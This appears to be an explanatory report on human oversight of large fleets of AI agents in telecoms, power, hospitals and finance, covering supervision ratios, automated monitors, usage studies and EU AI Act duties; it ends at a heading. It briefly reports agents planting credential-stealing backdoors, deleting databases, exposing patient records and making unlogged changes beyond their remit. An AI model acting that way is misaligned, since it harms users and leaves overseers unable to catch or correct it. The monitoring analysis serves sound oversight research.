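# Human oversight of large fleets of AI agents in critical systems

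## What does it mean to oversee a fleet of AI agents?

Human oversight of AI agents means noticing when software that acts on its own goes wrong, and stopping or correcting it. A person can oversee one agent by watching it work, much as they might look over a colleague's shoulder. But organisations now run hundreds or thousands of agents, some of them in power supply, transport, hospitals, payments and telephone networks, where a fault can affect a great many people. With too few people to watch every agent closely, oversight depends on how much of the agents' work people see, how soon they see it, and what power they have to intervene.

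### Agents, fleets and a network at night

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools or machines, where a chatbot only answers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, describe the usual construction. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, sits inside ordinary software that runs it in a loop. The model produces a plan for the next step, the software carries the step out, the result goes back to the model as fresh input, and the loop starts again. ("Plan" here describes what the output looks like. Nobody need assume a mind behind it.)

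Automatic systems have run power stations and telephone exchanges for decades, but AI agents differ in how their actions are determined. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." With conventional automation, engineers specify the response to each situation in advance, and people can inspect and test those responses before switching the system on. An agent works out its course of action while it runs, so people can test the system that generates procedures beforehand, but not the finished procedures.

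A hypothetical mobile operator runs 50 AI agents overnight, each looking after the masts in one district, with one engineer on duty. At two in the morning, a mast starts dropping calls. The agent for that district reads the mast's records, traces the problem to a wrong setting, corrects it and checks that calls connect again. The 50 agents are a fleet, meaning many agents running at the same time under one organisation's responsibility. The engineer is their supervisor, the person responsible for noticing when agents go wrong and able to intervene. Because people use the network to call ambulances, it is a critical system, meaning one whose failure endangers life or an essential service.

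Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes a live system close to this. One agent searches public sources for upcoming events, another works out whether the nearby antennas can carry the crowd, and a third shifts capacity or changes configurations and documents what it did. The company says work that took about an hour now takes a few minutes. Most operators have not reached this level of automation. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*, a vendor's page, puts typical network automation at levels 2 to 3 of the telecom industry's autonomy scale, where software runs predefined fixes in some parts of the network. Agents that work out their own plans belong to levels 4 and 5.

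An agent's error in energy or transport can halt a facility or create a safety risk, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer is a nuisance, as a specialist points out in Deutsche Telekom's *How much can an AI agent decide on its own?* (2026). The 50 agents in the example are also probably copies, so if one misreads a certain alarm, all of them will misread it, in 50 districts and perhaps in the same minute. This is called correlated failure, and Reid and colleagues see no parallel to it in a workforce of people who each think for themselves.

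### Control and oversight

People use "oversight" for nearly anything that keeps an AI system in check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it to cover monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that this loose usage undermines attempts to design or judge such arrangements, and they distinguish control from oversight. Control means limits on what the system does, set beforehand or applied while it runs, to prevent failures. Oversight means noticing, judging and correcting, together with the management work around these tasks. They use "supervision" for both.

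On the night network, control might mean that the agents can change only the settings on a list, that no agent can restart more than three masts in an hour, and that none can change the routing of emergency calls. Foster argues for putting such limits outside the agent because checking every action it might generate is likely to be hopeless. A small separate program, simple enough to verify, should block forbidden actions whatever the agent proposes. Oversight is the engineer watching the alarms, the colleague who reviews the night's changes in the morning, and the meeting a month later where staff conclude that the list of permitted settings is too long.

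Control works very well for a fuel-injection pump, which runs far too fast for any person to supervise but whose designers know every condition it will meet. Manheim and Homewood point out that this kind of control depends on a known system and good feedback, and that nobody can write sufficient limits for a system whose surroundings change or whose range of action is open-ended. For example, a list of permitted settings does not prevent a permitted change that is wrong for the current conditions.

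Oversight has to catch that case. To do so, the supervisor must understand the system well enough to recognise a failure, and it must still be possible to correct it. Banks can often reverse a fraudulent payment the next day, but nobody can undo the harm from an ambulance call that did not connect.

The line between oversight and control is unclear even in Manheim and Homewood's paper. They first define oversight as either a governance function or something that happens after the fact, but then count watching in real time as "active oversight". They also admit that an inspector at the end of an automated production line could be doing oversight or control, depending on where management draws the boundary of "the system". For the engineer at the screen, a workable reading is that watching is oversight and pressing stop is control. This fits their remark that oversight meant to prevent harm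 needs a control to act through. An engineer who can see a fault spreading but cannot block the agent has full oversight and still cannot prevent the harm.

### Asking first or stepping in later

The operator can bring its engineer into the work in two main ways.

Prior approval, usually called "human in the loop", requires a person to agree before an action goes ahead. If a network fault occurs at two in the morning, the agent traces it, drafts a change to a setting and sends it to the engineer, who accepts or refuses it. Supervision by exception, or "human on the loop", lets the agent change the setting itself. The engineer steps in if an alarm goes off, and otherwise learns of the repair from a summary in the morning.

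(Some systems stop short of both. The assistant in RCR Wireless News' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026) suggests diagnostic steps and possible fixes, and the engineers take it from there.)

Prior approval lets an engineer catch a mistake before it takes effect, but callers go without service while the engineer reads, and every repair produces another request. Manheim and Homewood warn that some approval steps amount to ticking a box, in systems whose builders never meant the person's judgement to change the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who agree to prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to them. Prior approval or something near it still seems to be the common arrangement in IT networks. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals,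 in which 60% had AI recommend a fix that a person then triggered and 28.5% let it act alone.

Supervision by exception removes the waiting, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an exception. Foster calls the resulting rules escalation policies, and they balance the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of letting the agent carry on. The engineer is back to approving everything if the threshold is too low, and is not alerted to serious problems if it is too high.

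The supervisor also sees only what the records contain. *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the network vendor Extreme Networks, illustrates this with two imaginary nights. On the first, an agent repairs a fault within its limits, and in the morning a person checks a full account of its changes and reasoning. On the second, a home-made agent repairs a similar fault but also makes three changes that are broader than anyone intended and missing from the logs. The morning reviewer reads the logs, assumes that all is well and moves on. The executive has an interest in making home-made agents look bad, but even a diligent reviewer cannot make up for an incomplete record.

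Operators can also mix the two arrangements. Deutsche Telekom wants its networks to become steadily more autonomous while people still approve critical changes, according to Tomás (2026) in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. How well this works depends largely on who or what classifies changes as critical or routine, and on whether anyone checks the combined effect of many routine changes.

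### Five quantities

An organisation can have a human in the loop whose supervision doesn't keep pace with the fleet. Five quantities cover most of what matters when measuring whether it does.

The supervision ratio is the number of running agents per supervisor on duty, which is 50 to 1 in the example. Only supervisors on duty count, so if the operator employs ten engineers and nine of them are asleep at two in the morning, the ratio is still 50 to 1.

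Coverage is the share of the agents' activity that a person or an automated check examines. If the engineer reviews every tenth repair and no software checks the rest, coverage is 10%. Coverage doesn't measure how thorough the checks are. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise coding agents, found that they mostly skimmed. They used the agent's plan to judge what it had done, and passing tests to judge whether the code was correct. The study treats these habits as necessary adaptations, which seems fair, but a firm whose reviewers work this way could still report 100% coverage.

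Time to detect runs from the wrong action to the moment when a person or a check flags it. Time to respond runs from the flag to the moment when the action has stopped or somebody has put it right. Suppose an agent makes a bad change at 02:00, an alarm goes off at 02:20, and the engineer restores the old setting at 02:35. That is 20 minutes to detect and 15 to respond. Whether it is good enough depends on a number that has nothing to do with the staff, namely how long the fault takes to do serious harm:

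time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

If neighbouring masts overload within ten minutes, the engineer is already too late when the alarm sounds. Manheim and Homewood call this a speed mismatch and list it among the main ways supervision fails. With only a morning review, detection takes several hours.

Authority to stop covers who may halt an agent, how many agents they may halt at once, and whether they have the technical means. An engineer may have a stop button but need a director's approval to press it, or have approval but no button. Having both may still not be enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work well on agents, and that rollback may be impossible after irreversible actions. Halting an agent halfway through a repair can also leave the mast worse off than before, unless the operator has prepared a safe state,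 a condition in which the system can stop without doing further harm.

Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude way to combine some of this where nothing better exists: multiply the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Say that checks examine 40% of the agents' actions, catch 70% of the faults among them, and that the engineer repairs half of those in time. Then

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14

so supervision catches and repairs about one fault in seven. The sum assumes that faults fall evenly across checked and unchecked work, and checks aimed at the riskiest actions should do better. Its real use is in showing that one weak factor drags down everything else. The two times and the authority to stop all enter through the last factor. If nobody on shift may stop an agent, remediation during the night drops to nearly zero, and perfect monitoring will not bring it back.

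### Why the ratio alone misleads

The supervision ratio is the easiest of the five to state. It resembles an older management concept, the span of control, which is the number of subordinates one manager can direct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already exceed the span of control of the humans who answer for them, especially where few people answer for many agents. It attributes this to the speed and volume of what agents do, which the supervision ratio does not measure.

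Suppose each of the 50 agents makes one repair a day and the engineer needs a minute to check a repair. That is 50 minutes' work. Now suppose each agent shifts capacity between antennas once a second. The ratio is still 50 to 1, but the fleet takes 4.32 million actions a day, and checking them all at a minute each would take 72,000 hours. More generally:

supervisors needed = agents × actions per agent per minute × share checked by a person × minutes per check

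If every action in the busy fleet is checked, this gives 50 × 60 × 1 × 1, or 3,000 people on duty at all times. One engineer working without a break could check one action in 3,000.

Most shifts of capacity are trivial, so a sensible operator would have software screen them and send a person only the few that look odd. This is why Foster treats supervising a large fleet as a problem of allocating scarce attention. The approach is reasonable, but it means that evaluating oversight requires examining the screening rather than the headcount.

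The quiet fleet is not automatically safe either. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 50 repairs need 500 minutes, which is more than an eight-hour shift. *Law at the Speed of AI*, drawing on Zhu and colleagues, says the scaling problem is worst for this kind of work, which is easy to do and hard to verify. Averages are also misleading when problems arrive together. When 50 copies react to the same false alarm, the engineer gets a day's worth of decisions at once, and even at a minute each, the last district waits about 50 minutes.

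### Where the evidence comes from

Critical operators such as power companies, water utilities and hospitals have published very little about large fleets, and rarely report any of the five quantities. Most of what is known comes from AI companies, which run agents in bulk on their own code and research, and from robotaxi firms, whose staff help driverless cars remotely. Reid and colleagues surveyed deployment in mid-2026, consulting organisations that included online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They found mostly internal productivity tools and tightly restricted customer-service agents.

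Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other settings, and it applies less well to critical systems. Software suits agents unusually well because programs can test the output and errors tend to surface quickly. A robotaxi can often pull over and wait for instructions, although Manheim and Homewood note that this works only if somebody is there to notice. A hospital ward or a power grid may have neither automated tests that catch errors quickly nor a safe way to stop. Telecoms is a partial exception to the lack of public evidence, but the available accounts come largely from operators and their suppliers and are mostly about speed. Deutsche Telekom reports how much time its network agents save, but not how many engineers watch them at night or what share of their changes anyone checks.

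## How much supervision do agents in critical systems get today?

The mobile operator in the earlier example ran 50 agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report of September 2026. The count is Anthropic's own, from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the company plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures.

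An AI company's research platform gives an idea of how far agents can outnumber the people available to check them, though it is not a critical system like a power grid. Its agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. At one minute per check, the rate used for the engineer earlier, checking every decision by hand would take about 22,400 people on duty at all times, or about three people for every four agents.

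So software does nearly all the checking. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor screens every action before it goes ahead and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system goes through the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Coverage is therefore 100%, yet by this route people look at about one flagged transcript in 2,000. (Staff presumably see a good deal more in the course of directing the agents. On the scale the company uses, a human supervises even the work that Claude "leads".)

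### From reading to acting

A fleet of agents of any size is less risky if it can only read data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracks how far agents have moved beyond reading, using 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools come in packages called servers, and all follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, used a Claude model to sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen human experts labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

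Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) repeats the figure as a change in the tools that agents use, which slightly overstates the evidence. A download means that somebody installed a package, but an agent may then call the tool many times or never. Download figures also exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and Stein had to assume that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool in it. Action tools make up only 36% of the tools published.

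The data also skew towards programmers, with software and IT servers making up 90% of downloads, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Still, the trend looks real, because the action share rose even faster, from 21% to 71%, among tools from registered companies, which are less likely to be hobby projects.

Much of that growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools like these rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. They make agents harder to supervise. If the night network's agents have one tool that restarts a mast and another that changes an antenna setting, the operator can permit the first and forbid the second. The operator can't separate actions this way when an agent has a single tool that can click on anything in a browser. Stein points out that the same browser tool can download a file the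 agent needs or a piece of malware, so somebody has to judge each use in context, which becomes arduous as the uses multiply.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studies how the company's customers use its models. Part of it covers the public API, through which other firms build Claude into their own software. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading one file. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand, so they had a Claude model examine each call along with the instructions and conversation around it. The model judged whether a person was involved and whether there was any safeguard, and scored the action for risk and autonomy.

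On these ratings, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and the typical case was an email to a customer.

Those percentages are fairly reassuring, but even a small percentage of a large fleet's actions can be a large number. If a fleet made a million tool calls a day in the same proportions, 8,000 would be irreversible and 270,000 would show no sign of human involvement. Reversibility is also less reassuring in a critical system than in an office, because restoring a mast's old setting doesn't recover the phone calls that failed in the meantime.

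Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because, when researchers validated the ratings, the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a message that a human wrote, when the agent's job is only to moderate that message. The model was nearly always right when it found nobody involved. But the study lists as a limitation that a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, outside the transcript. The 73% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the human involvement visible in the exchange itself. It also includes people who only give the agent an instruction, whether or not they are in a position to notice a mistake.

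Involvement also drops as the work gets harder, from 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security holes. Anthropic offers two explanations. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one becomes less practical, and they may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Neither explanation is reassuring for operators of critical systems. Tracing a fault through a failing network takes many steps, so if the first explanation is right, people will tend to drop out of that kind of job unless the operator designs another way to keep them involved.

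The risk and autonomy scores are averages for clusters of similar actions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Most clusters scored low on risk, but a few scored high on both measures. The most extreme of these consists of attempts to plant backdoors for stealing access keys (risk 6.0, autonomy 8.0). The company believes many such cases are security tests but can't confirm this, because a simulated theft and a real one can look the same based on the information available to the model.

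### Less oversight, or a different kind?

The other half of the study follows people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could see whole sessions. By default, the user approves each action before the agent takes it, but users can also turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

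More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions' experience. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Oversight may be weakening as people get used to the agent and stop checking what it is about to do. At a 9% interruption rate, 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users move from approving actions in advance to intervening only when needed. The fact that these users interrupt more often supports this, since people who had stopped watching altogether would not do so.

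The second reading is probably right about some users, but the interruptions are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The researchers had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind. So perhaps a third to a half of interruptions look like a supervisor catching a problem, and in some of those the user was only adding a detail they forgot. The company also acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approving everything.

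To judge how well people supervise agents, we would need to know how many mistakes nobody interrupted. If 10% of turns contain a mistake worth stopping, a 9% interruption rate is excellent supervision, provided nearly all the interruptions land on those turns. If 30% of turns contain one, most mistakes get through even if every interruption lands on a mistake. The study has no figure for missed mistakes, so it can establish that people's behaviour changes with experience but not whether they catch more or fewer mistakes than before.

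The same problem affects a figure from inside the company. Between August and December, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions could easily have fallen because the agent improved and needed less help, so the drop is little evidence of whether staff would notice the failures that remain.

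Claude Code users also work in a different setting from people who supervise fleets. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. Even the longest 0.1% of turns had reached only about 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months before, and they then shortened somewhat. A typical user has an agent on screen and gets a natural chance to check its work every minute or so. The engineer on the night network has 50 agents and no such regular chance to check them. Stepping in when something looks wrong may work well for the typical user but fail completely for the engineer.

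Pauses by the agent could make up some of the difference. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. These questions would help an overstretched supervisor see where the agent's instructions are unclear. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments. Pauses also don't help when an agent makes an error without asking a question. If 50 copies misread the same alarm this way, the engineer gets 50 wrong repairs.

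The company concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agents, but the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe independently supports it.

The study's other limits mostly concern how well its results generalize. It covers one provider, and the provider's own model did the rating. Nearly half of the API calls were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to catch. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to long jobs with many steps. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, well before the August count of 30,000 agents. To protect privacy, the researchers left out any cluster with too few calls or customers, so if two electricity companies were letting Claude agents switch circuits, the published results might not show it.

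### Power, water, networks, hospitals and banks

Neither Stein nor Anthropic set out to count agents by critical sector, and what can be pieced together from their data is patchy.

Stein's data reveal little about agents in power and water. Stein puts industrial, logistics, health care, public safety, sustainability and regulatory work into a single "other" group, which holds 5% of the published servers and about 1% of their downloads. Utilities may use agents more than these figures suggest, since a power company has every reason not to publish the tools that connect to its control room. Stein treats the counts as a lower bound because they leave out private tools. The data therefore can't show how many agents work in power stations or waterworks, or whether those agents advise or act.

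Communications networks are better documented because operators have described their own systems. Deutsche Telekom's agents take action, while O2 Telefónica's assistant only gives advice. Deutsche Telekom describes three jobs its agents do, but not how many agents do each job or how many people approve critical changes. TechTarget's survey covers corporate IT in general, so it is only a rough guide to where networks may be heading.

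In hospitals, the visible uses of agents are mostly advisory. Stein found some published tools for medication management, but tools for high-stakes occupations generally help with the less dangerous parts of the job. Medical tools process images, for example, and do not authorise prescriptions. In Anthropic's sample, one cluster of calls retrieves patients' medical records on request. Its risk score of 4.4 is among the highest in the study, but its autonomy score is only 3.2, which fits an agent that does roughly what it has just been told to do. Even modest uses can go badly wrong. Stein cites cases in which mistakes by deployed agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

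The strongest evidence of agents taking actions comes from finance. To judge the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US government survey in which workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration, but high-stakes financial occupations have far more of them than this general pattern predicts. The number of published servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where mistaken payments are harder to recover. The Bank of England has been working with the AI Security Institute on this monitoring so that financial authorities can see such trends early. Publication doesn't show whether a payment tool is in use, or whether it runs inside a bank or on a hobbyist's laptop.

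In Anthropic's ratings, a cluster of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy, one of the highest scores in the study, but only 2.2 for risk. Stein lists cryptocurrency transfer tools among those that can do immediate and irreversible financial damage. Trading differs from transferring, and some of the trades may have been simulated. But a bank that used scores like these to decide which actions a person should review would give the trades low priority.

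Stein also cites a survey of 306 practitioners that addresses autonomy more directly. Finance and banking was the second most common field for agents, named by 44% of the 69 who answered that question, just behind technology at 48%. Some 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That is real supervision if the person reads the steps. However, the summary doesn't report banks separately, and a step limit doesn't show how many agents are waiting for the same person.

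Srikumar and Nguyen are more pessimistic. In a July 2026 opinion article, they argue that firms from banking to health care are putting agents into critical functions without the monitoring that regulators assume they have. They imagine a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. They offer no count of banks or agents, so the claim rests on their judgement of the field. They also cite a real case from a technology company, Meta, where an internal agent in March exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A hospital trust without Meta's engineers might take longer to detect a similar fault.

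The table puts these pieces side by side, with Anthropic's own fleet for comparison. "No figure" means none of the works discussed above gives one, though a regulator or an operator may have published it elsewhere.

| Setting | What agents do | Advise or act | Agents running | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | No separate data | Unknown | No figure | No figure |
| Water | No separate data | Unknown | No figure | No figure |
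| Communications | Predict crowds and shift antenna capacity (Deutsche Telekom); suggest fixes (O2 Telefónica) | Both | No figure | People approve critical changes at Deutsche Telekom; no staffing figure |
| Hospitals | Process images (Stein); retrieve patient records (Anthropic) | Mostly advise or retrieve | No figure | No figure |
| Banks and finance | Make payments (Stein); trade cryptocurrency (Anthropic) | Able to act; use inside banks unknown | No figure | No figure |
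| Anthropic's internal platform (AI company, for comparison) | Research and engineering | Act | About 30,000 (Soni) | Automated monitors, with about 50 cases a week going to people (Mint); no staffing figure |

### Where a ratio can be worked out

Nobody can calculate a supervision ratio for any of the five critical sectors from this evidence, because it includes no counts of agents or supervisors.

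Anthropic's fleet has 30,000 agents, but we don't know how many people watch them. With 3,000 people the ratio would be 10 to 1, and with 30 it would be 1,000 to 1. The 50 cases escalated each week allow a rough guess for the last stage of review. If each case took one person a full day, ten people working five-day weeks could handle them all, which is 3,000 agents per reviewer before allowing for nights and weekends. This leaves out the researchers who give the agents their tasks and read the results, and who may well notice most of the problems.

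The ratio of agents to supervisors is roughly visible only in Claude Code, where each interactive session has a user. It is about one to one, or a few to one for people who keep several sessions open. The evidence that people step in when needed also comes from Claude Code, so the most encouraging findings about supervision by exception come from people who supervised very few agents.

The operator of a critical system could probably work out its ratio of agents to supervisors in an afternoon, since the software that runs the agents has to keep track of them and the shift rota lists the people. Outsiders would need to see the ratio at the busiest hour as well as the average, and how many of the agents can change something without asking. The ratio alone would not distinguish a hospital with 200 agents that summarise notes from an equally staffed one with 200 agents that adjust infusion pumps.

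## What supervision do laws and regulators require?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest law on the subject, requires that competent people be able to understand, watch and stop any AI system that it classes as high-risk. These duties don't bind anyone yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act does not require operators to count their agents or supervisors, but some older rules, for share trading and small drones, set limits that an inspector can measure.

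### What the provider must build

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the mobile operator buys its 50 agents from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the operator is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* (official text as of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

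The people who do the overseeing must then be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it did
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

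For the engineer overseeing the network at night, this would mean a screen that shows what the agents have changed, a way to undo the changes and a way to stop the agents. It would not require a second engineer, even if the fleet grew from 50 agents to 5,000. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a camera feed. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but this requirement does not apply to police and border authorities where the law considers it disproportionate.

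### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, covers deployers, the organisations that run the system. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator "without undue delay". They must report serious incidents immediately.

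For an ordinary fleet, the firmest numerical requirement is to keep logs for six months, but nobody has to read them. The time limit for reporting a serious incident starts only when the deployer identifies the incident, so a deployer that takes a week to notice one can still report it on time. A regulator might say that a week's delay breaches the duty to monitor, but the Act doesn't specify how quickly monitoring must detect incidents.

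The Act also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so the deployer can put one engineer on the night shift or ten. The best argument against leaving one engineer with 5,000 agents is probably that the engineer lacks the "necessary support", or that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that way. It is hard to predict whether a court would accept either argument.

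*Regulating AI Agents* interprets the Act as weaker still, arguing that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers have no obligation to implement them. That seems too strong, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and the clause about their freedom to organise resources presumes that they will implement the measures. The paper is more convincing on the narrower point that a general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly oblige anyone to set up a complex oversight arrangement. For example, if the instructions call for "adequate supervision", the deployer decides what is adequate.

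### Which critical systems count

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The Austrian regulator RTR summarises the annex's critical-infrastructure entry as covering safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the entry a "narrow gateway".

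The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest how narrow it is.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets; optimising a network; predicting its load |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to match the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without triggering any change |
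| Water | Sensing pressure in the drinking-water supply; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas and heating | No example | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance; robots that patrol a heating plant and only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control centre of a likely outage |

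The agents on the night network would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, even though people use that network to call ambulances. The agents adjust masts to keep the service running, which looks a lot like optimising a network.

The outage-warning system is exempt partly because it only alerts the control centre, where a person decides whether to switch loads. If the power company let the software switch loads itself, the system could lose the exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a company can take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The shift from reading to acting that Stein measured could therefore bring more agents under the Act, provided their operators realise that the change has made their systems high-risk.

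It won't always be obvious whether a system is high-risk. One of the Commission's examples treats software that detects grid anomalies as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, but another exempts anomaly detection where a human operator checks the results. The law firm Arthur Cox takes the draft guidelines to mean that human involvement has no effect on classification, which is hard to reconcile with the second example. The Commission also exempts a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm isn't direct, though it acknowledges that the system's errors could affect grid stability.

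The draft is stricter about general-purpose agents. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes those uses. Splitting a job between several agents may not avoid the high-risk classification either. Enzai, a vendor with an interest in compliance work, reads the draft as treating a coordinating agent and its sub-agents as one system. But the guidelines aren't binding, they were still a draft in September 2026, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

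### When the duties start

The duties for uses on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force a week before that date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Annex III duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. *Regulating AI Agents* cites late technical standards as a key reason for the delay. The standards should explain what the high-risk duties mean in practice. According to the paper, they are expected in the last quarter of 2026.

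Besides changing the dates, the Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically counts as one if its failure wouldn't endanger health or safety. A mast agent whose mistakes could block emergency calls might still count under this test, even if the Commission's examples suggest otherwise. The Omnibus also requires organisations to "support" their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

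Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer. According to the Commission's draft, a system in service before a cut-off date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but it predates the final Omnibus. AI companies release new models every few months, so a fleet operator would want to know whether replacing the model inside its agents counts as a significant change.

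### Rules that can be measured

Share-trading programs raised the same problem years earlier, because they can place thousands of orders before a person has read one. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, adopted in 2016, requires firms that use such programs to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Firms must also apply limits on price, value and volume to orders before sending them. Both the trader in charge and a separate risk function must monitor the trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. In the terms used earlier, the regulation limits the time to detect and requires full coverage and a means to stop.

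The United States relies more on limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or whose price or size suggests an error. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule doesn't explicitly require a stop button or set a deadline for alerts.

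Neither rule fixes a ratio of programs to traders. For small drones, Part 107 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, also from 2016, sets a default limit of one drone per pilot at a time. An operator that wants a higher ratio has to make a safety case to get a waiver from the agency. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight.

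These rules have an advantage over the AI Act because an inspector can measure compliance, for example by counting drones or by triggering a test alert and timing it. They also cover activities that are much more uniform than the work of AI agents, which makes it easier to choose the right thing to measure. Later amendments may have changed details of these rules.

### Guidance, and what binds

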